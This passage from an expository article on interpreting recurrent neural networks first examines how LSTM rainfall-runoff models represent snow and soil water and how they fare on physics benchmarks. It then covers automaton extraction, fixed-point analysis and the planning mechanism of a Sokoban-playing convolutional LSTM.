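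Unlike an amount of stored water, a cell's value has no physical unit and can be negative. When the forget gate reduces that value, the equations don't require the missing amount to appear in the river or the air, so an LSTM can create or lose water. It may also spread its representation of snow or soil water over many cells, or represent either as the difference between two cells, instead of keeping each in its own cell.

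### Cells that follow snow

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues trained two tiny LSTMs of ten cells each, one for a snowy river basin, where 56 per cent of precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing, and one for a basin without snow. Each day's prediction used the previous 365 days of precipitation, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapour pressure. The researchers gave the networks no snow data and trained them only to predict discharge. The NSE on later years was 0.76 for the snowy basin and 0.72 for the other.

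They first used integrated gradients to estimate how many past days influenced each prediction. In the snowy basin, the number was below 10 to 20 days in summer but 140 to 150 during the spring melt, long enough to reach back to the start of winter. In the snowless basin, it was 10 to 15 days in summer and rose to about 120 in the wet season. Both patterns fit what hydrologists would expect.

The team then compared each cell with the stores in an established traditional model. In the snowy basin, several cells correlated strongly with that model's snow store. The team traced which inputs affected the most strongly correlated cell in one test-period sample. Precipitation raised its value and sunshine lowered it, but only at temperatures around or below freezing. The value began to climb in October 1999, when temperatures dropped, and fell again as the weather warmed.

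Correlation alone would be weak evidence, because anything with a yearly cycle can correlate with snow. Two smooth yearly cycles that peak a month apart have a correlation of 0.87, even if one of them only tracks the date. This cell's response to precipitation and sunshine makes it less likely that it only tracks the date. But the snow figures came from another model, not from measurements, which Kratzert and colleagues call "far from optimal". They also couldn't explain why cells correlated more strongly with stored groundwater in the snowless basin, although groundwater and other slow sources supplied less of the flow there (44 per cent compared with 66).

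### Probes for soil water and snow

Comparing cells one at a time misses information spread over several of them, so Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, used probes that take all the cells as input. They trained one LSTM on 669 basins in Great Britain. It received daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (how much water the air could take up if the ground never ran dry), plus 21 fixed facts about each basin, such as its soil and land cover. Like the earlier networks, it had no data on soil moisture or snow depth.

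Each probe was a linear formula

ŝ(t) = β₀ + β₁c₁(t) + … + β₆₄c₆₄(t)

where the c values are the LSTM's 64 cells and ŝ is the estimated amount of soil water or snow. A penalty on the β weights pushed unhelpful ones towards zero. The team fitted one set of weights for all basins, so a probe could succeed only if the cells stored the information in much the same way everywhere.

As a control, Lees and colleagues fitted probes to cells from the wrong basin and to cells from the wrong time of year. The table gives median correlations with soil moisture at four depths. The figures they report for the correct cells alongside these controls differ slightly from those in their main result, and they don't explain why.

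| Soil depth | Main result | Correct cells, as given with the controls | Cells from another basin | Cells shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

British basins get similar weather, so even memory cells from another basin predict soil moisture fairly well. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation that a linear formula accounts for. For the second layer, this is 81 per cent with the basin's own cells and 58 per cent with another basin's, so much of the main result is not specific to the river.

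The snow result covers only the 33 of 669 basins that get more than 5 per cent of their precipitation as snow. The median correlation in these was 0.84, which means the probe describes about 71 per cent of the variance (0.84 squared), not the 84 per cent that Lees and colleagues report. When they fitted a snow probe to all 669 basins, its weights went to zero and it detected nothing, because snow hardly matters in most of Britain.

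The probes track changes in a quantity better than its average level. In unusually wet or dry basins, the soil moisture estimates rose and fell at the right times but around the wrong average. Using a small neural network as the probe largely corrected this, as did giving the linear probe a separate constant for each basin. Those constants supply the average from outside the LSTM, so the second correction doesn't show that the cells contained it.

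The soil moisture figures are also calculations, from the ERA5-Land dataset, which a computer model of the land surface produces from weather data. A high correlation therefore shows that the LSTM's cells and another model's soil layers respond similarly to the weather. The median correlation with satellite estimates of moisture near the surface was lower, at 0.64. The satellite data aren't a perfect standard either, since their median correlation with ERA5-Land was only 0.50.

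### From correlation to use

Lees and colleagues conclude that the LSTM gets the right results for physically plausible reasons. They argue that training shaped the cells only to reduce errors in predicted discharge, so whatever the cells hold must help reduce those errors. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a probe can find information that the output doesn't depend on. Soil moisture closely follows recent rainfall and evaporation, and almost any running total of the two would correlate with it.

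The inference is still safer here than in many other networks, because melting snow feeds rivers and a model can't predict the spring flood well without some information about the winter's precipitation. In the snowy basin, inputs affect predictions long afterward, which suggests that the LSTM uses such information. It's less certain that the LSTM uses an amount of snow in the way a hydrologist would.

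Researchers could test this by changing the cells on a day in March so that the probe reads 50 millimetres less snow, then letting the LSTM continue with the same weather. If the cells work as a snow store, the LSTM should predict less river flow over the following weeks, by roughly the missing amount in total, and mainly on warm days. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect. Lees and colleagues changed the data they gave their probes, but not the cells inside a running LSTM.

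Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) intervened on the inputs instead, with less reassuring results. In *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, they estimated how an isolated pulse of precipitation, temperature or potential evapotranspiration affected an LSTM's predicted flow over the following days, in 672 North American catchments where the LSTM predicted well. In more than 70 per cent of the rain-dominated catchments, a brief rise in temperature increased the predicted flow even without rain. Warmth should reduce flow there, because it dries the soil. In snowy catchments, the LSTM often responded to potential evapotranspiration as if it caused snowmelt, probably because it rises and falls with temperature.

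The full study, *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* (2025), concludes that such learning can make forecasts less robust in extreme weather and a changing climate. Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes, including misleading seasonal patterns, training on very different kinds of river together, and processes missing from the inputs.

Temperature and potential evapotranspiration normally rise together. If the LSTM assigns the whole drying effect to potential evapotranspiration, the effect of temperature alone could have the wrong sign even though the combined effect of a warm day is right. The model would still misrepresent how a catchment works, but the error would do less harm to forecasts.

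The probes are also limited, as Lees and colleagues acknowledge, to quantities that somebody has already named and estimated. Traditional models contain soil and snow stores too, so these are unlikely to explain why LSTMs predict better. LSTMs may do so because of how they combine the stores with facts about each basin, or because of cells that nobody has matched to anything, which might reflect reservoirs or water withdrawals.

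### Six concepts for 5,203 basins

In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (July 2026), Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman tried a way of finding concepts without choosing them beforehand. Distillation means training a simpler model to copy a more complicated one. They started with SHAP, an attribution method that divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. Each input's share is the average effect of adding it, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

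Suppose a model predicts a flow of 10 from average inputs, 30 with heavy rain alone, 20 with wet soil alone and 80 with both. Heavy rain adds 20 if it is included first and 60 if it is included second, so its SHAP value is the average, 40. Wet soil adds 10 or 50, so its value is 30. Together they account for the full rise of 70. With thousands of inputs there are too many orders to try, so software estimates the values.

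The LSTM had a hidden state of 256 numbers and took as input 14 daily series over 365 days, plus 51 fixed facts about each basin. Levinkopf and colleagues analysed only the 10% of days with the highest flow in each basin. For each of these days, SHAP gives 5,110 scores for the daily series alone. The researchers summarised these scores over seven periods, from the last three days to more than six months earlier, recording the direction, strength, timing and concentration of each series' influence. A clustering algorithm then grouped days with similar patterns of influence, producing two broad groups with three clusters in each.

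| Suggested name | Main influences on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Subsurface flow | Slope and shallow groundwater, with recent rain counting against it |
| Delayed snowmelt | Snow on the ground and temperature |
| Steep saturated runoff | Steep slopes and rain two to four weeks earlier |
| Rainfall-runoff | Rain in the past week and slope |
| Wet-soil storms | Rain and soil moisture |
| Convective flash flood | Rain in the past two days and steep slopes |

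Next, the team trained a small network, the encoder, to turn the LSTM's 256 numbers into six probabilities, one per concept. A decoder then calculates the flow as

ŷ = W₁p₁ + … + W₆p₆ + b

where the p values are the probabilities and the weights W and constant b depend on the basin. If a day is 80 per cent snowmelt with a weight of 5 and 20 per cent rainfall-runoff with a weight of 2, and b is 1, the result is 5.4. Another network calculates the weights from the 51 facts about the basin.

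Over 5,203 basins, the copy had a median NSE of 0.70 on years the team kept out of training. Replacing the decoder with an ordinary, opaque neural network that received the same six probabilities and basin facts gave a median of 0.60. A linear decoder with the same weights for every basin reached 0.25.

These scores measure fidelity, because Levinkopf and colleagues compared the copy with the LSTM's predictions rather than with observed discharge. The LSTM's own median score against observed discharge was about 0.60, which equals the opaque decoder's fidelity but measures accuracy instead. The copy's 0.70 doesn't mean that it forecasts floods better than the LSTM, since a perfectly faithful copy would also miss any flood the LSTM misses.

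Fidelity was below 0.70 in half of the basins, so the copy's output often differs from the LSTM's, and Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies. The researchers reasonably defend many of the worst scores by arguing that these came from rivers whose flow hardly varies, where small errors produce a low NSE.

It is less clear what the concepts explain. They are named after kinds of flood, but the six probabilities must also carry information about flood size, because the weights are fixed within a basin and all the day-to-day variation in the copy's output comes from the probabilities. A label such as "80 per cent snowmelt" doesn't reveal this. The encoder and the network that sets the weights are opaque too. A snowmelt concept doesn't show that this LSTM worked out snow for itself, because its inputs included snow and soil moisture.

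Levinkopf and colleagues describe the names as candidates that need further work with their hydrologist. They also warn of "interpretable misinformation", in which a systematic error by the LSTM receives a plausible explanation. To guard against it, they want forecasters to see the model's past errors alongside its concepts.

### Physics tests from outside the network

A flood model can also be tested without examining its internals. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark with 37 tests of whether hydrologic models respect the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. Many of the tests run a model twice with one input changed. For example, a storm on Tuesday must not change Monday's flow. The software generates new weather for each run and does not give the model the pass marks.

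One of the 32 models evaluated was an LSTM with publicly released weights, from the same line of models as Google's flood-forecasting system. 26 of the 37 tests could not be run on it, 24 of them because they need quantities such as evaporation, stored water or heat, and the LSTM outputs only runoff and discharge. It passed 5 of the remaining 11 tests and failed 6.

| Failed test | Result | Requirement |
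|---|---|---|
| Same weather in hourly and daily steps | Runoff differed by 73.8% of precipitation | At most 10% |
| Largest storm scaled up to ten times | 7% of the added rain ran off | At least 10% |
| Two years without rain | Flow stayed near 0.3 mm a day | Steady decline |
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Runoff changed by 0.088 mm per mm of evaporative demand | At least 0.10 mm |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Runoff differed by 8.4% of the rain | At most 5% |
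| 120 mm of rain added on one day | Later flow fell by up to 0.18 mm a day | No fall |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. The LSTM has no input that gives the length of a time step, so it treats an hourly rate of rain as a daily one. That would matter only if somebody used it with hourly data. The LSTM narrowly failed the warming test, and the direction was right in every run. Evaporative demand changed along with temperature in this test, so the result is consistent with LSTMs handling the two better together than separately, although one model is weak evidence.

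The extreme storms are more worrying for flood forecasting. The released model predicted that only 35 of 526 millimetres of added rain would reach the river, although the test catchment's soil can hold just 320. For an LSTM with a simple linear output, like those of Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues, one possible cause is that the output has an upper limit. The output is b + Σ w(k)h(k), and every hidden value h(k) lies between −1 and 1, so the prediction can never exceed b + Σ|w(k)|, however much rain falls. With ten weights of 2 and a b of 1, the limit is 21. The released model has a different kind of output, which gives a range of possible flows, so this may not be why it failed.

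Hydrologists have disagreed for some time about how well LSTMs handle extreme events. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested the concern that LSTMs become unreliable when they extrapolate. Lees and colleagues cite the paper as a sign that LSTMs can handle extremes absent from their training data, while *HydroTuring* cites it for the claim that learned models get worse faster than well-calibrated traditional ones.

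The test setup limits how far these results apply to real rivers. Most of the tests use one invented catchment with artificial weather. The LSTM also needs inputs that the benchmark doesn't supply, such as air pressure, so Li and colleagues derived them from other data. They set some of the catchment's properties to their averages in the LSTM's training data. They say that they tested the released weights with these improvised inputs, not Google's full forecasting system, and that they can't always tell whether the model is violating physics or is just far outside its training data.

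Traditional models did not do much better than AI models overall. The 22 process-based models passed 76 per cent of the tests that could be applied to them, and the seven AI models passed 74 per cent. One process-based model let 363 millimetres of water into soil with room for 320, and another evaporated 27 per cent more than the air could take up. The LSTM passed 45 per cent of its tests, but five of the seven AI models were versions of a single network designed to conserve water, so the AI average is a poor guide to LSTMs.

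The benchmark's developers also showed that a model can score well on NSE, the usual accuracy measure, without conserving water. They fitted two simple models to the same artificial discharge record. One conserved water and had an NSE of 0.97, while the other lost 15 per cent of its incoming water to a hidden leak and still had an NSE of 0.93, well above the 0.75 that a common guideline rates as very good. Similarly, in the earlier four-day river example, a model that predicts every day's flow 15 per cent too low has squared errors that add up to 1.125, compared with 14 for predicting the average flow every day, so its NSE is 0.92.

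### Networks with water stores built in

Some researchers replace the LSTM's free-form memory with stores that have to balance. Their building block, the mass-conserving perceptron, updates a store X as

X(t+1) = X(t) + U(t) − G_O X(t) − G_L X(t)

where U is the incoming water, G_O is the share that flows out and G_L is the share lost, for example to evaporation. Training determines how these gates respond to conditions. If a store holds 100 millimetres, 10 arrive, G_O is 0.05 and G_L is 0.02, then 5 flow out, 2 evaporate and 103 remain. The store resembles an LSTM cell with a forget gate of 0.93, except that the model accounts for the missing 7 per cent.

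*Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) added soil processes to one such store step by step and tested the results in 15 American catchments. The best versions came close to an LSTM's accuracy. Hydrologists can debate findings such as that letting water drain downwards improved accuracy in dry and snowy basins but reduced it in rainy ones.

*A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (Jawad, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that connects five stores: water on leaves, snow, upper soil, groundwater and the stream. The paper reports competitive accuracy in 50 catchments and compares the snow store with independent snow observations. Researchers don't need a probe to find the snow in such a model, because the designers decided where it would be. But the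 gates are still small learned functions, so people have to plot them to see what they do.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of LSTMs across 513 American catchments. They trained their models one catchment at a time, so each model could not learn from many rivers together, as an LSTM can. So far these models make the computation much easier to see and appear to lose little accuracy, but they have been tested on fewer and less varied basins than LSTMs have.

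Balanced stores don't guarantee sensible behaviour either, because a store can balance and still release its water at the wrong time. The five mass-conserving networks in *HydroTuring* lost or gained less than 0.001 per cent of their water, yet each failed between two and six tests. In one, runoff rose by 1.17 times the amount of rain added to a storm.

### LSTMs in operational flood warning

Google's system issues real-time river forecasts in more than 80 countries, many for places with no river gauge. In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence behind the system. The original evaluation counted a flood as correctly predicted if the modelled flow and the real flow crossed their own flood thresholds within two days of each other. A model that always predicted half the true flow could do well on that measure.

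When the reviewers used thresholds from the real river for both and required the right day, the system caught fewer than 6 per cent of ten-year floods (those of a size expected about once in ten years). Only about 7 per cent of its ten-year flood predictions were correct. Requiring the right day alone lowered the median F1 score for five-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20.

These criteria are strict. A flood predicted one day late counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although the warning might still be useful on a large, slow river. Separate thresholds are also a recognised way to correct a model whose predictions are consistently too high or too low. GloFAS, the established global system that Google used for comparison, also scored lower under these criteria. The review therefore shows that both systems are much less precise than the published scores suggest, but it does not show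 that forecasters would do better without the LSTM.

Forecasters can also keep a traditional model and use a network to correct it. AGU's *AI boosts National Weather Model flood prediction accuracy sixfold* describes a network that learned to predict the errors of the US National Water Model, which forecasts streamflow across the country. Combining the two made predictions four to six times more accurate. Vinh Ngoc Tran, one of the developers, called the performance of a purely AI model "quite poor" for floods. Hydrologists can still inspect the traditional model's snow and soil stores, but the network's correction remains opaque.

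## A recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

Probes suggest that some LSTM cells track snow, but they don't show how the network uses that information from one day to the next. This is the hard part of explaining any recurrent network, because the same weights act at every step and their effect depends on a hidden state that all the earlier steps have shaped. Researchers therefore have to explain how the state changes, which attribution scores for the inputs don't reveal.

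One of the most detailed explanations so far is of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers had already used two older methods to describe much simpler networks completely.

### Networks as finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each input. One that rejects any string of 0s and 1s containing three 0s in a row needs four states, and anyone can check its work by hand. Three of the states record whether it has just read no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that the string has already contained three in a row.

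Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) turned small recurrent networks into automata of this kind in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. A companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains the steps. The researchers divide each hidden unit's range, from 0 to 1, into equal parts. With two parts per unit, each unit is either low or high, so a network of three units has eight possible regions. They treat every region that the network actually enters as a state, and record which region each symbol leads to. A standard algorithm then merges states whose differences don't affect the outcome.

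In one test, a program generated a random ten-state automaton. Without looking at it, the researchers trained networks of six or ten units on 1,000 strings and extracted exactly the same automaton from the networks. The networks usually misclassified less than 1 per cent of the 65,535 strings they were tested on, while the extracted automaton made no mistakes on strings of any length. It therefore described the rule better than it described the networks, because it left out their errors. In a medical system, people would most need to know about such errors.

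The result also depended on how finely the researchers divided each unit's range. Some divisions produced automata with more than 100 states, and Giles and colleagues chose the small automaton that appeared most often, which is sensible if a small one exists. The number of possible regions also grows quickly with the number of units. Dividing the ranges of 256 units into two parts each gives about 10⁷⁷ regions, although a network would enter only a tiny fraction of them.

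Later methods avoid dividing up the units. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) presents one that queries the network, whatever its size, and is easy to apply to LSTMs. For networks that correspond to a small automaton, the extracted automaton generally agreed with the network more than 99 per cent of the time. In one failed attempt, the method reached 134 states after about three minutes and then ran out of time. The 134-state automaton's accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

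In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) extracted faithful automata for every language in a standard set of small test languages. Extraction worked better when they kept training a network after it had learned its language perfectly, because the extra training compressed its hidden states. Two networks with equally good outputs can therefore differ in how easy they are to describe.

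Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, name medical diagnosis as a field where such rules would be valuable. But patient records aren't strings of 0s and 1s, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be generated by a small automaton.

### Fixed points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, accept that the hidden state moves through a continuous space and look for places where it stops. They call a state a fixed point if the network, once there, stays there. A single unit with the following update is enough to show why these points matter:

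h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + x(t))

Without input, this unit has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. If it starts at 0.1, its next values are 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and it settles at 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles at −0.96. The unit can therefore store one yes-or-no fact. At 0.96, a single input of −1 lowers it to 0.72, and it then returns to 0.96. A single input of −3 lowers it to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96, which reverses the stored fact.

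The two outer points are attractors, and 0 is the tipping point between them. Large networks have similar tipping points called saddles, which draw the state in from most directions and push it away along a few. Because of this push, simply running the network doesn't find them. Sussillo and Barak instead search for states that minimise

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

where F(x) is the speed and direction in which state x is moving. At a fixed point q is zero, and very small values mark places where the state moves slowly. Around such points the network behaves almost like a linear system, which mathematicians know how to analyse.

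They tried this on a network of 1,000 units that received pulses of +1 or −1 on three inputs and had to remember the latest sign on each, which gives eight possible memories. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and 16 were saddles. The other two had no obvious use. When the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one memory, the state came closer to a saddle before crossing to the next attractor. They could therefore describe the network as eight attractors connected by saddles, although nobody had designed it that way.

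*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) applies this approach to networks that sort user requests by purpose. When each purpose was about equally common in the training data, sentences with the same purpose ended up in the same region of the state space. The regions for rare purposes were less distinct, which helps explain why the network handles rare requests badly.

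### When fixed points miss the mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) found a case where the fixed points reveal very little. They trained recurrent networks to produce outputs with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model, using only random noise as input. A hidden Markov model jumps at random between hidden states, each of which makes certain outputs more likely. Their simplest example had two states and a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step.

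Without noise, the network's activity always settled to the same fixed point, so the network does not have one attractor for each hidden state, as one might guess. With noise, the activity moved around a loop, slowing down in two regions and passing quickly between them. Each slow region corresponded to a different output.

The researchers traced the switching to particular units. Two larger groups accumulated noise until they activated one of two sets of three "kick neurons", which pushed the state out of its slow region. Silencing the kick neurons kept the network in one region, and doubling their activity made the state overshoot the other region. Changing units outside the noise-accumulating groups did not disrupt the switching. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the task had only a few hidden states and three possible outputs, and the researchers had specified the target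 process themselves.

### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A single wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, and the effect may not show for dozens of moves.

Programs for such games often have a built-in planner that simulates possible moves and compares the results. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network without one, which learned by trial and error from rewards. In the version that later researchers studied most closely, the network gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 for each step and 1 for pushing a box off a target. The original network solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels, and it solved more levels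 when given extra computing time before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, though a large collection of good habits might produce something similar.

The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, which work like ordinary LSTM layers but use small sliding filters instead of full tables of weights. Each layer's hidden state is a stack of 32 channels, each a grid with one value per square of the board. Before each move, the network runs its three layers in order three times, and it carries the hidden state over to the next move. Since the filters are 3×3, a signal mostly travels one square per layer, though a shortcut also spreads averages and maximum values over the whole board.

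In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and published a version with 1.29 million parameters. The player sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, apparently to give the network time to compute, even though every step lost points. When the researchers gave the network six rounds of computation before its first move, about 75 per cent of these early circles disappeared.

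### Evidence of an internal plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a network of the same design. For each square, they trained some probes to predict whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction, and others to predict which side the player would next step onto it from. Each probe was given only the 32 cell-state values at that square. These probes did far better than probes given the picture of the board, so the network must have computed something about its future moves.

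The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed chains that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. They also became more accurate when the network had more time. To test whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, plus the direction that led into the long route, and counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

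| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random control | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random control | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, but the probe directions did better in every layer. These tests used simple levels made for the purpose. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases on average, or 82.5 per cent if they counted success with any alternative direction that didn't immediately ruin the level. By the same two measures, they could redirect the player in only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent of cases.

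### How the network builds a plan

These experiments showed that the network had a plan and used it, but not how it made one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the weights. They first inspected all 96 hidden-state channels and found that many could be interpreted without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that the player will push a box to the right from there. They called the channels that store routes "path channels".

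| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Future pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Player movement | Future steps in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| Next action at the player's square | The coming move | 4 |
| Next action over the whole board | The coming move, copied to every square | 4 |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player | 8 |
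| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some are short-term and hold moves due within about ten steps, while others are long-term and hold later moves. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the later push passes to a short-term channel.

The network builds its routes with four mechanisms. Filters that respond to the board's colours activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player. Other filters, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then extend the routes from these squares. A box that moves right from one square arrives at the next square on the right, so the forward kernel activates "box right" there too. The backward kernel extends routes in the opposite direction, from the target towards the box. Separate,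 weaker kernels add turns, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

Obstacles produce negative activations, which the same kernels spread along the route. A dead end at the front of a route therefore weakens the activations at the squares behind it, all the way back to the box. In a mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues call winner-takes-all, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, leaving only the strongest direction active.

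To see how these mechanisms work together, suppose a box stands in a corner where one corridor leads right and another leads down. The box's square is square 1 of both corridors, and three free squares follow in each. The right corridor then ends at an obstacle and the lower one at a target. The player has room to push the box either way.

The numbers here are invented and much simpler than the real weights. The box adds 0.5 to square 1 in both directions. The target adds 1 to the last square before it, and the obstacle subtracts 1 from the last square before it. In each pass, every square also receives half of the previous values of its neighbours in the same corridor, and no value can go above 1 or below −1.

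| Pass | "Push right", squares 1 to 4 | "Push down", squares 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0, 0, −1 | 0.50, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.25, −0.50, −1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| 3 | 0.63, 0, −0.38, −1 | 0.63, 0.50, 0.63, 1 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.13, −0.50, −1 | 0.75, 0.63, 0.75, 1 |

For the first three passes, "push down" and "push right" have equal values at the box. The route to the right grows by a square in the second pass, but the negative values from the obstacle then cancel most of that growth. By the fourth pass, these negative values have reached the box, and "push down" leads by 0.75 to 0.50. If each direction then subtracts the other's value, "push right" falls to −0.25 and "push down" stays positive at 0.25, so the player pushes the box down.

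Hardly any of this relies on the part of an LSTM that is supposed to provide long memory, so the components' names are a poor guide to where the plan is. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the forget gates' values with averages, performance fell by only 2.7 per cent. Doing the same to the cell state at the start of each move reduced it by 21 per cent, and doing it to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level.

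### Testing the account

The most direct test of the labels was to take away the channels' memory. At every step, the researchers set the stored values of certain channels to zero and recalculated them from the previous view of the board alone. The channels could still carry brief signals but could no longer keep a plan from one move to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain this difference, because resetting just 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. But the other channels contribute something, and even without memory in the path channels the network solved over 40 per cent of the levels it would normally solve, perhaps because it can rebuild simple plans at every move.

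The researchers also changed activations to make the player take a different action from the one the network had chosen, and counted how often this worked.

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 53.2% |
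| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the player | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels come just before the output. The scores for movement channels are better evidence of a plan. The score for player channels is low partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude pushes. They argue that the older probes also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The large improvement for the player supports this, but the improvement for boxes is small and within the margins of error.

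Other experiments tested individual mechanisms. When the researchers removed the connections through which "box down" and "box right" suppress each other, two equally good routes stayed active. In another level, they turned the negative values near a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. On 512 levels, making negative values positive prevented pruning in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

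The best-known test uses boards far larger than the 10×10 boards used in training. The original output stage accepts only one board size, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe. On large boards, the path activations faded after 10 to 15 squares. If plans grow through repeated filtering, stronger filters should extend them further. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a 40×40 version of a level it had previously solved only at 20×20. It also raised the largest solvable zigzag level from 15×15 to 25×25.

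The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that 1.4 made the activations chaotic and trapped the plan in a loop. Strengthening only the path channels' filters worked less well than strengthening all the weights that update the hidden state. The explanation led to a successful change, which is one of the standards Sharkey and colleagues set for understanding a mechanism. But it doesn't fully account for why that change worked best.

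The team trained four more networks from different random starting weights. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each, compared with 38 in the main network. All four had similar extension kernels, and most of the networks showed a clear pattern of competition between directions. The automatic labels were imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent for box and player channels. Still, the replication makes it unlikely that the algorithm arose by chance in one training run.

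### Planning without measuring the route

The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes because a shorter route takes fewer passes to connect the box to the target, not because the network measures the routes. The researchers gave it a partly completed plan with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

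In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search for a plan, because they found no sign that it gave each plan a value and chose the highest-valued one. The 2025 paper describes pieces of route that compete by strength, and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The competition is well supported, but whether it counts as search depends on the definition, since an activation shows how well a route is connected, not how many points it will earn.

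### What nobody has explained yet

The 21 unlabeled channels make up more than a fifth of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, but didn't report removing them separately from the other non-path channels. Labels also describe channels only partly. When the researchers predicted the activations of box channels from the objects on the board and the future moves, the average correlation was 0.66, so the predictions captured less than half of the variation. They regard 0.66 as a minimum, because simple yes-or-no features can't express gradual changes or rejected plans.

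The tidy extension kernels are averages, and most individual filters don't match the ideal pattern exactly. Many are shifted or have one or two extra squares. The account also doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Sometimes moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, changes the plan for no apparent reason. Such unexplained changes hardly matter in a puzzle, but they would be a serious concern in a medical system.

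### Why this network was easier to read

The network's design made it easier to interpret. Each channel has the same layout as the board, so a value near the top left of a channel concerns the top left of the board, give or take a square or two. The hidden state of a river-flow LSTM, by contrast, is a list of numbers whose order has no meaning. Such a layout isn't essential, since Torre and colleagues explained networks without one, but the behaviour they studied was far simpler.

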